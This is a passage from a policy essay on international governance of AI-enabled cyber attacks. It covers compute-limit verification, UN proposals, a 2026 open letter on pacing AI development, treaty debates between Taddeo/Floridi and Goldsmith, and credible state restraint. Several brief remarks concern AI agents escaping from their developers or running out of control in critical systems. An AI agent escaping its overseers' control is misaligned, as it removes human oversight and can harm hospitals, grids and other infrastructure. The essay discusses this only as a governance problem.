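Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to verify a treaty that limits the training of AI models. Chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the data and settings, so that inspectors could repeat small parts of the training and check that the fingerprints matched. Governments would track chip sales to prevent anyone from building up a large secret supply. The method could show that a state had kept a promise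 not to train models above a certain size, or had trained them only in permitted ways, without making it hand over the model.

A treaty limit on the computing power used to train models would cover the next generation of models, but not those that already exist. Running an agent takes far less computing power than training its model, so an attacker with an open-weight model could stay below any practical limit. The limit would also need regular revision. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years developers could achieve the abilities the limit was meant to prevent with 1/27 of the original computing power. Regulators also couldn't tell from a model's size whether its owner will use it to find flaws or to repair them.

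Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something similar at a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed systems that would let states assess advanced models. He also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Shared reporting would be most useful for accidents, because a company whose agent escapes may report the escape, while a spy agency will not report its own operation.

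The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission, also focused on development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If the effort succeeded, it could slow the arrival of stronger attacking agents and give defenders time to repair their systems. The letter doesn't specify when or how much to slow down. A slowdown wouldn't restrain people who attack with today's models, and if only American companies slowed down, others would have time to catch up.

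### The case for rules and the case against

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi called for international rules in *Regulate artificial intelligence to avert cyber arms race* (2018). They feared that AI systems would respond to attacks automatically and escalate conflicts before people could intervene. They wanted states to agree on legitimate targets and proportionate responses, and allies to test their AI defences against one another and share any serious flaws they found. They also wanted an outside body such as the UN to monitor compliance.

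Allies could run the joint tests and tell each other about flaws without trusting their enemies, so these are the easiest parts to achieve. Rules on targets and responses could prevent some accidents between states that want to avoid war, for example by limiting what a defensive agent may do on another country's computers. The outside monitor is the weak point because it would depend on evidence held by victims, AI companies and intelligence services, and it could do little about criminals.

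The law professor Jack Goldsmith had made the opposite case in *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011). He doubted that the major powers shared enough interests to agree on meaningful limits. The United States would have to give up strong attack and spying abilities. Russia and China wanted to restrict political content, and regarded American support for people evading censorship as hostile. Even if states agreed on terms, Goldsmith argued, they couldn't verify compliance, because they couldn't reliably identify who had attacked them.

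Much of what has happened since supports Goldsmith. Russia's proposed protocol again mixes hacking with extremism and public disorder, and the eleven norms remain voluntary. Agents make verification harder because they make it easier to use hired helpers and false flags. But Goldsmith's argument is strongest against arms control between rivals. It applies less to the Budapest Convention, most of whose members want to catch the same criminals. A member can benefit from the others' help without verifying what they are hiding.

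His objections also apply less to narrow rules than to broad ones. Few states gain much from an uncontrolled agent in any country's hospitals or nuclear command systems, including their own. Even rivals might therefore keep a shared duty to warn each other when they lose control of an agent, at least when the state that lost control expects to be found out or to suffer damage itself.

### Promises without a treaty

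A state can also announce limits on its own behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals have little reason to believe a bare promise, because it is easy to make. A government can make its promise more credible by "tying hands", or arranging to suffer if it breaks its word. For example, it could make the promise publicly, so that voters and allies would hold a breach against it.

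Patell and Guest see two main weaknesses in the promise. If AI makes a country much stronger, the gain from breaking the promise may come to far outweigh the original penalty. The government's intentions may also change, since the people who made the promise will eventually leave office. But rivals may already doubt that the country could gain such an advantage or would abuse it, so even a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent a war.

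Promises about today's attacking agents involve smaller stakes, so the penalties for breaking them could be smaller too. But penalties work only if someone can discover the breach, and a government that secretly sends an agent into a power grid suffers no damage to its reputation if nobody can attribute the attack to it. Actions that remove an option are more convincing. For example, a state could tell software makers about flaws that its own agents might have exploited. Once the makers and their customers had repaired those flaws, the state could no longer use them. Rivals could check the repairs, but they couldn't know how many other flaws the state had kept secret.
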